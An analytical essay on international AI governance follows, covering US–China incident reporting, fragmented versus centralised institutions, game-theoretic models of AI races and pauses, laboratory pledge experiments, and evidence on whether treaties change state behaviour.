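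Incident reporting serves the interests of both the US and China, because neither government wants the other to mistake an accident for an attack. It also risks little competitive loss, because a warning need not include technical secrets. The two governments discussed an emergency channel in September 2026, but it was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster. Compliance is hard to observe, however, because if a government keeps quiet about an accident inside a laboratory, the other may never find out.

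Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model, so theft is easy to define. Both governments want to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing weights, but each might want the other's. The country that is behind also gives up more by promising not to steal. Intelligence agencies steal in secret, and a victim may not notice the theft or be able to prove who did it. An agreement not to steal weights would work much better among allies, who have less reason to steal from one another.

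Limits on training are the weakest candidate for a separate agreement overall. The two governments share an interest in them only if both believe that a very powerful model could escape control or cause a disaster, and that this danger outweighs the advantage of building it first. An agreement can cap computing power, but the cap can quickly go out of date. Outside observers can see large data centres but not the work done inside them.

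Training limits are much harder to agree on than accident reporting because their purpose is to hold back stronger models, which brings a competitive loss. That loss also makes doubts about whether each country can detect violations more serious. If China concealed an accident, the United States would miss a useful warning. If China concealed a training run while American companies waited, the United States could lose its lead in the technology. Uncertainty that is tolerable in an agreement on accident reporting can therefore prevent or end an agreement on training limits.

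These tests measure how easy an agreement is to reach, and an easy agreement may be shallow. The argument for starting with easy agreements is that small steps can lead to larger ones. Keohane and Victor describe trade and arms talks as sequences in which each party made its next move depend on the other's last. But a government's record of honest incident reports is only modest evidence that it would keep to a limit on training, because it would gain much more by lying about training.

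### What a divided system loses

Separate agreements can leave some dangers uncovered. Suppose governments make one agreement to prevent biological misuse through a company's own service and another to protect model weights from theft. Even if both work as intended, they might not cover a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, which would let users remove the safeguards from their own copies.

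Agreements can also work against each other. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives the example of hydrofluorocarbons, industrial gases that do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The Montreal Protocol encouraged their use as substitutes from 1987. Governments did not agree to phase them down until the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which gave countries many years to do so.

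When several forums are available, governments can take a dispute to the one that suits them best, a practice known as forum shopping. Developing countries wanted to discuss intellectual property in the UN's trade and development conference, but rich countries resisted. Over developing countries' protests, they pushed the subject towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO. Cihon and colleagues report that the US has led most successful moves of this kind, but weaker players can also use the tactic. Campaigners against landmines left a slow UN process and won the Ottawa Treaty banning them. Companies also choose among forums. Leading AI firms took part in the OECD's expert group while seeming to give UN discussions less priority.

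Duplicated work across forums is hardest on countries and organizations with few staff. Each forum requires delegates, travel, reports and machine learning specialists, and a small country or charity cannot attend them all. Kerry and colleagues see some duplication as useful because it lets governments compare methods, but that benefit goes mainly to governments with the staff and money to take part in several forums.

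Separate talks also make it harder for negotiators to trade a concession on one issue for a gain on another, a practice they call issue linkage. At the Kyoto talks, Russia and nearly all developing countries would not accept measures to limit emissions unless they were paid. Linking emission rules to a market in credits provided some of the money. Officials discussing only emissions, or only finance, could not have offered that exchange.

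### One central body

A single institution would address several of these problems, and Cihon and colleagues looked at the history of other fields to see what the drawbacks would be. Their example of success is the WTO, whose rule that each member must treat all others equally became the foundation of world trade. The WTO had so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with it. The UN's environment programme had no such power over the hundreds of environmental agreements, which led to turf wars and contradictory policies.

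Central bodies take a long time to build, and longer as membership grows. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26% cut in tariffs in eight months. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. The trade comparison is rough because the later talks covered more than tariffs. Still, AI companies could release many generations of models in the time taken by either the later trade talks or Kyoto.

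Once established, a central body can be hard to change. In the 1990s, the International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, had great difficulty reforming its rules on participation. A single body also lets lobbyists concentrate on one institution, although a scattered system favours powerful players with the resources to take part in every forum. And if a flagship AI institution failed publicly, governments might refuse to try a better one.

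Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central body could be better than fragmentation if it is well designed and has a manageable set of issues, but worse if it is badly designed. They acknowledge that the WTO had strong American support, so its success may owe as much to American power as to its structure. They recommend watching whether AI bodies contradict one another, whether they cooperate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. Two of the gaps they named in 2020, AI-enabled cyberwarfare and machines able to do every task better than people, were still open in late 2026.

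Fragmented arrangements sometimes merge. The WTO grew out of a general trade agreement and many regional, bilateral and sectoral ones. That took decades, so it gives little reason to expect AI institutions to merge before the risks become severe.

### A framework with protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and duties and leaves the details to later treaties, called protocols. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine a worldwide version for AI, separate from the Council of Europe's convention. Members would accept broad commitments on safety and on sharing benefits. A regular conference of the parties would then negotiate protocols on narrower questions, such as how to test models. Its main attraction is that it could keep rival groups of countries in one treaty. Without it, Villalobos and Maas can imagine one treaty among the United States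 and its allies about model safety, and another, led by China, for countries that feel excluded and want more help with development.

Such a design preserves some advantages of both a regime complex and a central body. Governments can settle issues at different speeds, and they have a permanent forum where they can notice gaps and trade concessions. Small states know that they will have a seat when the detailed talks begin. Keohane and Victor also saw value in this. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, the Belfer Center's summary of their argument, gives the UN climate convention a continuing role as an umbrella that provides a legal framework, information and a place to negotiate.

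Speed is where the design most often disappoints. Villalobos and Maas compare how long protocols took to enter into force after the convention they belong to:

| Convention | Protocol or later agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
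| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |

Ozone was an easier problem, so it is limited evidence that determined governments can move quickly. Keohane and Victor point out that substitutes for the harmful chemicals were often cheaper, so countries had an incentive to comply. An AI protocol on incident reports might progress as quickly as the ozone agreements did, but one on training limits would probably resemble the climate agreements.

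Villalobos and Maas recognise the danger and propose a hybrid. Governments would write specific, binding rules immediately where they already agree, and leave disputed questions for protocols. They cite the convention on hazardous waste, which contained detailed rules for transport but postponed liability. Their treaty would also list the protocols that governments must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and make access to markets or technology depend on complying with the rules.

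The hybrid would fix vagueness only on issues where governments already agree, because a duty to negotiate does not oblige them to reach a result. Most protocols are also open only to parties to the main convention, so a government that refused the whole framework could not join the one narrow protocol it liked. Separate agreements would give a country as hostile to global AI institutions as the United States is now more opportunities to join.

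### Trading safety for access

Another way to combine the two forms is to make only a small part binding. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the Geneva-based ICT4Peace Foundation, proposes three layers. Binding rules would cover loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Governments and developers would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods, incident formats and documentation. Everything else, including content, data and industrial policy, would remain a national decision.

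The binding rules would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations that also show abilities well beyond those of earlier models. The lower figure is ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. A UN scientific panel would review the threshold at fixed intervals.

Stauffacher takes the idea from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed to require extra capital, closer supervision and plans for orderly failure only from banks whose collapse would endanger the world's financial system. National authorities kept control of the rest. The precedent supports a narrow scope better than it supports binding rules, because the international banking standards are non-binding and take effect through national law.

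According to a UN report that Stauffacher cites, 118 countries belong to none of the major international AI initiatives. Many of them have little hope of building a frontier model, and would see a treaty on extreme risks as a way for the leading countries to stop others from catching up. Stauffacher therefore wants countries to negotiate safety rules and access to technology together. Access would mean help in adapting open models to local needs, shared regional computing centres, and public funding for models that anyone can use, such as Switzerland's Apertus.

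A made-up example shows why a package can succeed where separate agreements fail. Positive numbers are gains and negative numbers are losses.

| Agreement | Countries with frontier developers | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on dangerous models | +3 | −1 |
| Access to technology | −2 | +4 |
| Both together | +1 | +3 |

Countries without AI developers would reject the limits on their own, and countries with developers would reject the access agreement on its own, but both sides gain from a package that combines the two.

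The result depends on the limits being worth +3 to the countries with developers. If they were worth only 1, the package would leave those countries 1 worse off and they would refuse it. In the real negotiation their gain could easily be that small. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and were promised peaceful technology in return. Under the AI proposal, the threshold would at first restrict only the few countries with frontier developers, and those countries would also supply much of the access. In exchange they would mainly get restraint from one another, and offering computing centres to Kenya does nothing to make the United States and China trust each other's limits.

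Another difficulty is that the safety duties would begin when the treaty took effect, while access to the technology would arrive over many years. Stauffacher warns that much of the Global South believes the nuclear powers never fully delivered what they promised, and insists that help with AI must be early and funded. Sharing technology could also conflict with the safety duties. Open models are a good way to share it as long as they stay below the danger line, but nobody can recall a model that later turns out to be above that line.

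### Pax Silica as a club

Governments can avoid bargaining with rivals by leaving them out of an agreement. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, a non-binding text on protecting AI supply chains, with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, a group that the United States launched in December 2025 to reduce reliance on suppliers that could use their position as leverage.

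The declaration covers sensitive technology, from materials to software, and critical infrastructure such as ports, energy and computer networks. VOA reported that the signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), a reprint of the State Department's announcement, lists five proposed working groups on security and resilience, innovation policy, the use of AI in key industries, supply chain cooperation, and secure trade hubs.

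Supply chain security passes the four tests far more easily among these partners than it would if China took part. They share an interest in dependable supplies, and protecting those supplies strengthens their competitive position. But the declaration serves commercial and national security at least as much as AI safety, and it does not limit what members' own companies may build. Bean defends the wider initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, but records complaints that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

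China's foreign ministry objected the day after the announcement. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed ideological divisions and closed, exclusive groupings. China had launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July with 29 founding members. By November it had 37 members, mostly from the Global South, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* (2026), an editorial in a Hong Kong newspaper. This is close to the split that Villalobos and Maas feared, but the blocs are not fully separate. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration, Australia agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety and governance.

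A closed club can eventually set rules for outsiders. In 1989 the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering. It rates countries against its standards, and the Carnegie Endowment paper describes how private banks reduce their business with countries on its blacklist. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted the standards. Pax Silica's members would find it harder to put that kind of pressure on China, which they have left out, because they still depend on it for refined minerals. China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, according to International Energy Agency data cited by The Standard.

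## When a promise without enforcement is kept

The members of Pax Silica have little reason to break their declaration, because secure supplies benefit each of them. A promise between rivals not to build something is much harder to keep, even if it has the same legal status. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, helps explain the difference.

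Agreements on a common standard are the easiest to keep. Two governments that want to exchange reports on AI accidents both gain from using the same format, and neither gains from switching later. Guzman and Meyer call such an agreed solution a focal point. They expect governments to comply however it is chosen, so a non-binding text is enough. They rank this as the least significant of their explanations for soft law. Agreements on frontier AI usually require governments to do more than adopt a shared format.

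### When trust is enough

Suppose two governments, A and B, each decide whether to make their companies test new models thoroughly before release or to race ahead. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B plays safe | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A plays safe | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments prefer mutual safety to any other outcome, so neither wants to cheat a partner that keeps its word. They may still both race, because a government that is alone in playing safe gets the worst result. Theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

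Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will play safe. Playing safe then gives A an average of 4p, and racing gives it 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Playing safe is at least as good as racing when 4p is at least p + 2, or when *p* is at least 2/3. If *p* is 0.5, playing safe is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so A races. If a summit declaration raises *p* to 0.7, playing safe is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so A plays safe even though nobody has threatened it. A declaration that raised *p* from 0.3 to 0.6 would not change A's choice, because 0.6 is still below 2/3.

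Signing may not raise confidence at all. A government that has already decided to race gets a payoff of 3 if its rival plays safe and 2 if its rival races, so it also gains by signing and having others believe it. If honest and dishonest governments would both sign, a signature is weak evidence of what either will do. Actions that would disadvantage a racing government, such as letting foreign testers examine a model before its release, are better evidence.

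Governments can also make the promise more likely to be kept by reducing the harm to a party that plays safe alone. If an early warning let A react in time, raising its payoff in that case from 0 to 1, A would need only 50% confidence that the other party would play safe too.

### When each side would like to cheat

The problem changes if a lead over the rival is worth more than shared safety.

| | B holds back | B cheats |
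|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by cheating whatever B does, and so does B whatever A does. Both therefore cheat and get 1 point each, though they could have had 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a cooperation problem. Trust does not help, because A gains 2 points by cheating if it is certain that B will hold back, compared with 1 point if it is certain that B will cheat.

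But governments deal with one another repeatedly, which can make a promise worth keeping without a court. Suppose each government holds back until it sees the other cheat, then never holds back again. Let *T* = 5 be the payoff from cheating alone, *R* = 3 the payoff from mutual restraint and *P* = 1 the payoff from mutual cheating. Let *d* be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one, which is low if the government is impatient or expects the dealings to end soon. Let *k* be the number of rounds before the other side sees the cheating.

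Restraint brings *R* in every round, for a total of R/(1 − d) once later rounds count for less. A cheat gets *T* for *k* rounds and *P* in each round after that, for a total of [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good if

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the right-hand side is 2/4, so the round in which the cheating is discovered must count at least half as much as the first. The table gives the lowest *d* at which restraint lasts.

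| Payoff from cheating alone | Seen after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| T = 9 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Verification lowers *k*, which achieves some of what people usually expect from sanctions. The penalty for cheating is that the other side stops holding back, and this penalty deters less if it comes late. Like a sanction, the penalty also hurts both sides, and a mistaken accusation could end an agreement that both were keeping. Rivals therefore need a way to ask about suspicious activity before they respond to it.

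Secrecy raises *k*, especially for limits on training. A decisive lead does more damage than secrecy alone because it raises *T* and can also protect the cheat from punishment. If the cheat is so far ahead when it is discovered that it keeps getting 3 in each later round instead of 1, the right-hand side becomes 2/2, or 1, and no government that values the future less than the present will hold back. Monitoring helps only if it detects the cheating before the lead becomes permanent.

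Even when restraint can last, it may not, because both sides cheating from the start is also stable. If each side can detect cheating after one round and *d* is 0.8, a government does better by holding back for as long as its partner does, provided it thinks there is at least a 14% chance that the partner will do the same. If *d* is 0.55, that chance must be at least 69%. Repeated dealings can thus turn a cooperation problem into an assurance game, in which a credible declaration can help, but only if cheating can be detected.

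### Models of an AI race

The same two governments may face different games on different issues. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in such situations, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination game. Researchers disagree about whether a race between countries is a prisoner's dilemma.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, its AI has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success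 at 1 minus its enmity. Enmity is 0 for a team that does not care who wins and 1 for a team that thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

The percentages below are the chances of disaster their formulas give when the maximum capability is 1. At that setting, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in capability.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
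|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, less hostile teams take fewer risks, and extra teams usually add danger. The researchers were surprised that danger also rises when teams know more about each other's progress. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This complicates the case for verification, because inspectors who reveal each country's progress could make both hurry. Inspectors who confirm only that each country is respecting a limit would reveal much less. The model includes no agreement, so it cannot show whether the teams would keep one.

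On this scale, a team loses no more in a disaster than the prize it hoped to win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit. It models a leading state and a lagging state that each choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant tasks. A state that races gets a speed advantage, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which harms both states. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from losing control on the same scale. Depending on *C*, the size of the gap and the value of winning, the states end up in one of four situations.

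| Situation | Who pauses | What a declaration can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both, whatever the rival does | Nothing, as neither state needs one |
| Trust | Both, if each expects the other to | Raise confidence |
| Subversion | Only the leader | Little, because the laggard prefers to race |
| Preemption | Neither | Nothing by itself |

Their formulas can be used to roughly estimate when two evenly matched states would race or pause in a winner-take-all contest decided largely by capability. Both race if *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust situation, which is the assurance game. Above 8.9 each pauses even if the other races. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30% of the prize, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so sharing the benefits of AI could make a pause easier to agree on.

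Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* have been rising since 2023, citing warnings from researchers, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. They also accept that competition still dominates relations between the leading states. Their evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government thinks the harm from losing control would exceed the value of winning. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes instead that governments in a geopolitical contest value relative capability over absolute safety. A state that slows down alone then loses security, so every state reduces its safety effort towards the lowest workable level. The two models' results differ because of these assumptions about what governments want.

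Both describe each state as a single decision-maker. So does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two identical players but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also matter. Roussel and colleagues note that leaders may put winning the next election above their country's long-term interest.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to a simulated race between developers. Pairs from a population of 100 developers compete over about 100 rounds for a large prize. Precautions cost money, and a developer that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast but may lose everything in a disaster. Developers tend to copy strategies that have paid well for others.

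If the chance of disaster is below about 33%, skipping precautions is better for the developers as a group. If it is above about 78%, they learn to take precautions without any rule. In between, precautions would be better for the group, but developers skip them. Punishing everyone who skips precautions helps in this middle range, but it can suppress useful risk-taking when the danger is low.

In Han and colleagues' model, two developers could instead promise each other to take precautions. The promise counted only if both made it, and either the partner or an outside institution slowed down anyone who broke it. Developers who refused to promise faced no penalty, but under most strategies that involved promising, a developer also skipped precautions if its partner refused, so honest developers did not fall behind. Unsafe behaviour became less common in the middle range of danger and stayed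 common where the danger was low. If punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers made promises and broke them.

This result supports voluntary entry into an agreement more than voluntary compliance, because in the model, those who join and cheat are punished. The model also assumes that partners see a breach by the next round. A disaster in the model harms only the developer that took the risk, so "better for the group" leaves out the public, which is a serious omission for AI models that could help somebody start an epidemic.

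*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents the newest model of how long rivals could keep an agreement that they monitor. In the model, two countries agree to pause frontier development but continue safety research. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond in time, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme, and this threat is credible because racing gives it 1 rather than the 0.6 it would get by waiting.

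The chance of timely discovery has to be at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or 32%. The same ratio appears in the repeated game, where it is the minimum weight on the future instead of the minimum probability of detection. A 32% chance is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. If a single success could be catastrophic, the agreement would need far more monitoring than deterrence alone requires.

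The time available to discover a secret restart also shrinks, because computing power keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's example, a lagging country that secretly restarted at the beginning of the agreement would need 12 months to catch the paused leader. It would need 8.6 months if it restarted after a year and 5.7 months after two years. Monitors therefore have to detect a restart sooner and sooner, and in month 19 monitoring starts to cost more than the agreement is worth to the parties. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries could not support one if it cost twice as much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, which is longer than the agreement would last in this example even with the cheaper monitoring. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the direction of these effects is more informative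 than the dates.

Negotiators can use the same reasoning to compare designs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes asking under which type of agreement defecting first would least improve a country's chance of winning the race. It concludes that verification would probably make an agreement more stable because a large lead would be harder to build.

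### Promises in the laboratory

Economists can test parts of this theory by giving people real money and letting them make promises to one another. Much of this work concerns climate change, where countries have to cut emissions together to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold.

For *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put 500 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool earned each player €0.05, but each player lost €15 if the pool fell short of a threshold. Players first proposed a group target and made a non-binding pledge, and then chose how much to contribute.

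The experimenters told some groups the exact threshold and gave others only a range. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of *w* chips, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*, so buying it pays only if 15/*w* is at least 0.95, which means *w* can be at most about 15.8. When the range is narrower than that, a player who expects the others to contribute enough wants to do so too, as in an assurance game, but when it is wider, players face a prisoner's dilemma. The results changed sharply at about that width.

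| Threshold, in chips | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups in the second row that did not guarantee they would avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. Players made pledges under the same rules throughout, so the incentives made their promises more or less reliable. Barrett, who developed the underlying theory, says that nature itself enforces the agreement when the threshold is clear, because each player knows that falling short will bring disaster.

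In an earlier experiment by the same pair, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups cooperated when they knew where the threshold was, even if they did not know how bad crossing it would be. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, all groups succeeded when the threshold was known, and uncertainty about it was particularly harmful when players did not know even the odds of each possible value. Governments are in that position with AI, because nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to cause a catastrophe, or how to assign odds to the possibilities. They could negotiate a limit on computing power, but crossing it would not itself cause a disaster, so the fear that kept the students to their pledges would be weaker.

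The sharp collapse may partly come from letting players contribute only once. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 participants play in groups of six over ten rounds, with everyone's contributions visible after each round. Each player had $40, and lost 90% of what was left if the group contributed less than the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, and the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that didn't know the threshold learned a narrower range.

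With a threshold of $120, 90% of the groups that knew the threshold from the start would have succeeded, compared with 30% of those that remained uncertain. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 raised the success rate only to 40%. A warning that narrowed it to $108–132 raised the rate to 70%, but with ten groups in each version, this gain over the uncertain groups was not statistically significant. Better science about when AI becomes dangerous might therefore help an agreement that already exists, but modest improvements might not be enough.

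Another set of experiments tested pledge and review, the system in the Paris climate agreement, in which each party sets its own commitment and the others examine it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, put 195 students into groups of five, and each group had 100 chips in total. If a group contributed 50 or fewer, each player was certain to lose €20, and the risk fell to zero at 100. In some sessions players graded one another on the German school scale, from 1 for very good to 6 for insufficient, either after the pledges, between two stages of contributions, or at the end.

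Players who expected review before or after contributing proposed group targets about 13 chips higher than players without review, but their contributions rose much less. Grading at the end had the largest effect on contributions, which were 19% higher than without review, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The average risk of disaster was still 62%, compared with 84% without review.

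Players who gave grades before anyone had contributed gave higher grades for large pledges, because they had nothing else to judge. At the end, they gave lower grades to people who had pledged a lot, since many had not contributed what they promised. Reviewers of AI companies' safety plans could also reward large promises that are later broken if they gave their assessments before the companies had to make any sacrifice.

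Individual free riders also did great damage. Barrett and Dannenberg defined a free rider as anyone who gave five or fewer of their 20 chips in the first stage. The 11 most successful groups had only one such player in total, while the six that failed completely averaged 1.7 per group. Other players responded to free riders by giving less in the second stage. High pledges were therefore necessary but not sufficient for success in this game.

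*Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which neither pledge and review nor starting with easier cooperation improved results. The easier start did not build greater trust, which weakens the argument that governments should begin with shallow AI agreements and deepen them later. Pledge and review did seem able to act as a safeguard. It has done better in some bargaining games, where players could test one another's willingness to cooperate before risking anything.

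### From students to governments

An experimenter can isolate the effect of review by running the same game with and without it, whereas nobody can observe how emissions would have developed without the Paris agreement. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a feature such as a vague threshold can by itself make people break promises.

These student experiments are poor evidence of how often governments would keep promises without enforcement. A student risks a few euros, answers to no voters, and never has to deal with the same anonymous players again. A government has a reputation to protect and can offer trade or technology in return for cooperation. These differences suggest that governments might keep more promises than the students did, but others suggest they might keep fewer. The students could see exactly what everybody had contributed, in identical chips, whereas governments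 would have to judge foreign laboratories from incomplete reports.

The climate games also leave out the central feature of an AI race, the chance to gain power over the other parties. A student who held back chips only kept the money, so the experiments probably understate a government's temptation to break an AI agreement. Their results apply best to problems in which the parties want the same outcome but doubt one another, such as reporting accidents.

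### When an unenforced promise is likely to fail

The models and experiments suggest six conditions that make a non-binding agreement more likely to fail:

1. A party gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep it, and expects no later loss that outweighs the gain.
2. The others would take longer to discover a breach than the cheat needs to build a lasting lead.
3. The parties expect their dealings to end soon, for instance because one of them is close to winning the race or may elect a government that will withdraw.
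4. Each party would cooperate if it trusted the others, but a party that intends to cheat could sign just as easily as an honest one.
5. Nobody can say, within a narrow range, where the danger begins.
6. An important party stays out or openly contributes little, and the others reduce their own efforts in response.

It would count against this list if rivals had kept a demanding promise for years even though neither could check on the other, or if an agreement with a clear limit, good monitoring and full participation had collapsed anyway. Shallow agreements, which require little change in behavior, would not test the list.

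## What other fields show about binding and non-binding agreements

Many writers on new dangers assume that a binding treaty changes conduct more reliably than a voluntary text. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), an article on screening orders for synthetic DNA, calls treaties "the strongest governance tool". Nobody can test that claim on AI yet, because the one treaty on AI is not in force. Economists and political scientists have tested it on pollution, human rights and trade, where governments have had decades to keep or break their promises.

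### Countries that would have acted anyway

A high rate of compliance can overstate an agreement's effect, because governments choose which agreements to join. Suppose ten countries promise to cut a pollutant by 20%, and all ten succeed. If eight of them had already passed laws that would produce the cut, the agreement changed what at most two countries did. Researchers call this a selection effect, meaning that members differed from non-members before the agreement began.

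In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that most treaties required governments to do little more than they would have done anyway, so the high rates of compliance that other scholars had reported were weak evidence of depth. A deeper agreement, which requires larger changes in behavior, gives each party more to gain by cheating and therefore needs heavier penalties.

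Selection can also make an agreement look worse than it is. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child deaths and vaccination, notes that some governments ratify human rights treaties without intending to keep them, perhaps to join an international organisation or deflect criticism. A researcher could then blame the treaty for bad conduct by those governments that would have happened anyway.

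Governments also choose whether to make an agreement binding. If they write binding rules mainly for problems they know how to solve, comparing binding with non-binding agreements partly means comparing easy problems with hard ones.

### Fifty-three treaties compared

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, combined the existing numerical studies of treaties among more than two countries. They searched 11 databases, sorted through 24,096 records and found 224 studies. Of these, 82 had enough detail for a meta-analysis, which statistically pooled 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

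The original studies measured things as different as child labour and emissions, so Hoffman and colleagues put the results on one scale by converting each to a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, given the noise in the data, but not how large the effect is, because a tiny effect in a very large data set can also produce a high z-statistic.

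Treaties on trade and finance had measurable effects in the intended direction, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. The finding on trade agrees with *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, a meta-analysis of 2,547 estimates from 71 papers. On average, those papers show that the WTO and its predecessor increased trade, although estimates differ widely and some are negative.

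*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports on a test of four mechanisms in treaties outside trade and finance: procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without it, Poirier, one of the researchers, says in *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview in Nautilus.

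These results weaken the idea that a treaty is the safe choice. If legal obligation were enough by itself, treaties without penalties should have shown some effect outside trade and finance. Most treaties, including the Council of Europe's AI convention, have no penalties. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties of this kind are unlikely to be worth the considerable effort of making them.

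The meta-analysis included only treaties, with no non-binding texts for comparison, so it does not show that soft law works. Declarations might have done even worse, since governments usually face weaker consequences for breaking them. A treaty can also appear to have no effect because there is too little good research on it, and Poirier and Hoffman accept that this is true of some treaties.

In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code meant to stop rich countries from draining poorer ones of doctors and nurses. Four years later, researchers questioned well-placed people in four high-income countries for *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*. Most reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code, as most had after 11 months.

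A government that intends to comply has less to fear from penalties and will accept them more readily, so some of the apparent benefit of enforcement may come from the kind of government that agrees to it. The finding that treaties negotiated in small groups did better than those with many members may have a similar explanation. Poirier himself suggests that the countries in a small group may already be like-minded.

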